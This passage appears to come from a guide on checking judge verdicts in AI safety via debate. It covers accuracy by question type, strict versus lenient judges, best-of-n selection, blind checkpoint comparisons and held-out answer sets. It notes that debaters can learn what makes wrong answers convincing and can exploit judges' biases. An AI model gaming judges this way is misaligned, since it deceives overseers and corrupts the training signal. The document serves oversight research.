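A developer should check the verdicts on a small scale before training, then keep checking as the debaters change. If a model trained on human verdicts will do the judging, both the model and the human judges need to pass these checks.

#### Accuracy by question type

Average accuracy can hide a type of question on which most judges are wrong. You can check for this by having five judges read each of 100 debates with known answers and counting the debates that at least four of the five got wrong. The judging costs about $1,650 at lay rates. If judges were right 78.6% of the time and all their errors were random, there would be about one such debate. If they were right 84% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 30% on the rest, there would be five or six.

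The first step is to read those debates. If the answer key is wrong or the honest debater left out the decisive fact, the remedy is to replace the question or fix the debate. If the judges share a misconception, the next step is to find other questions that depend on it and test them separately. Showing that judges are better than chance on one type of question takes about 150 questions of that type if they are right 60% of the time, and about 36 if they are right 70% of the time. Training should leave out any type on which judges aren't clearly better than chance.

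#### Direction of errors

An evaluation should record both the share $t$ of right answers that judges accept and the share $f$ of wrong answers that they accept, because the training signal is $t-f$. If judges are as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one, the signal equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is their accuracy.

Suppose a strict judge accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 90% and 50%. Both have a signal of 0.4, the difference between the two rates. But the strict judge is safer, because the lenient one rewards half of all wrong answers and so gives the model many more chances to learn what makes a wrong answer convincing. Debate can lead judges to accept fewer wrong answers, as it did for some of Elasky and colleagues' judges. If it lowered the lenient judge's 50% to 42% without affecting right answers, training would need about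 31% fewer verdicts.

Sorting the wrong verdicts by speech length, speaking order and the judges' prior beliefs can also reveal biases that the debaters could learn to exploit.

#### Accuracy as the debaters improve

A developer can imitate some of the effects of training without changing the model. The model writes 20 answers to each question, a debate is run about each answer, and the developer keeps the answer that the judges rate highest. If the verdicts are good, the chosen answers should be right more often than answers picked at random. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tested this on 10 programming questions with an AI judge. Choosing the judge's favourites without a critic produced answers that won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, though with so few questions the gains in accuracy weren't statistically significant.

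Having human judges assess 20 answers to each of 50 questions would take about 183 hours and cost $3,300. That sample is enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, but not a small one. Wells and colleagues point out that this method finds only behaviour the model already shows fairly often, whereas training can gradually produce behaviour that was almost absent at the start.

The next step is a short training run, with the model saved at the start, middle and end. Judges then assess debates from all three stages in random order, without knowing which is which. About 260 verdicts per stage are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 84% to 74%. If accuracy falls, researchers should change the rules of the debate or retrain the judges before continuing.

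#### A held-out set with known answers

Finally, the developer should set aside questions with carefully checked answers and never use them to train the model or choose the judges. These questions should be as similar as possible to the training questions, and the model shouldn't be able to tell the two sets apart. Software can often mark the model's opening answers to them, so the developer can easily repeat the test throughout training. With about 1,250 questions, a fall from 75% to 70% correct would be noticeable.

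The set can't show whether the model is right about questions that nobody can answer, so the developer has to rely on the other checks for those. How many errors are acceptable also depends on what the model will do. UK AISI's summary of the safety case for debate assumes that the model will work where some errors are tolerable. That might be true of a research assistant whose results people replicate, but not of a system that controls a power station.

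A team should never decide to continue training based on judges' ratings alone. If rewards keep rising while accuracy on the held-out questions falls, the team should stop the run, go back to the last version of the model that passed, and read the debates that the judges got wrong after that point.
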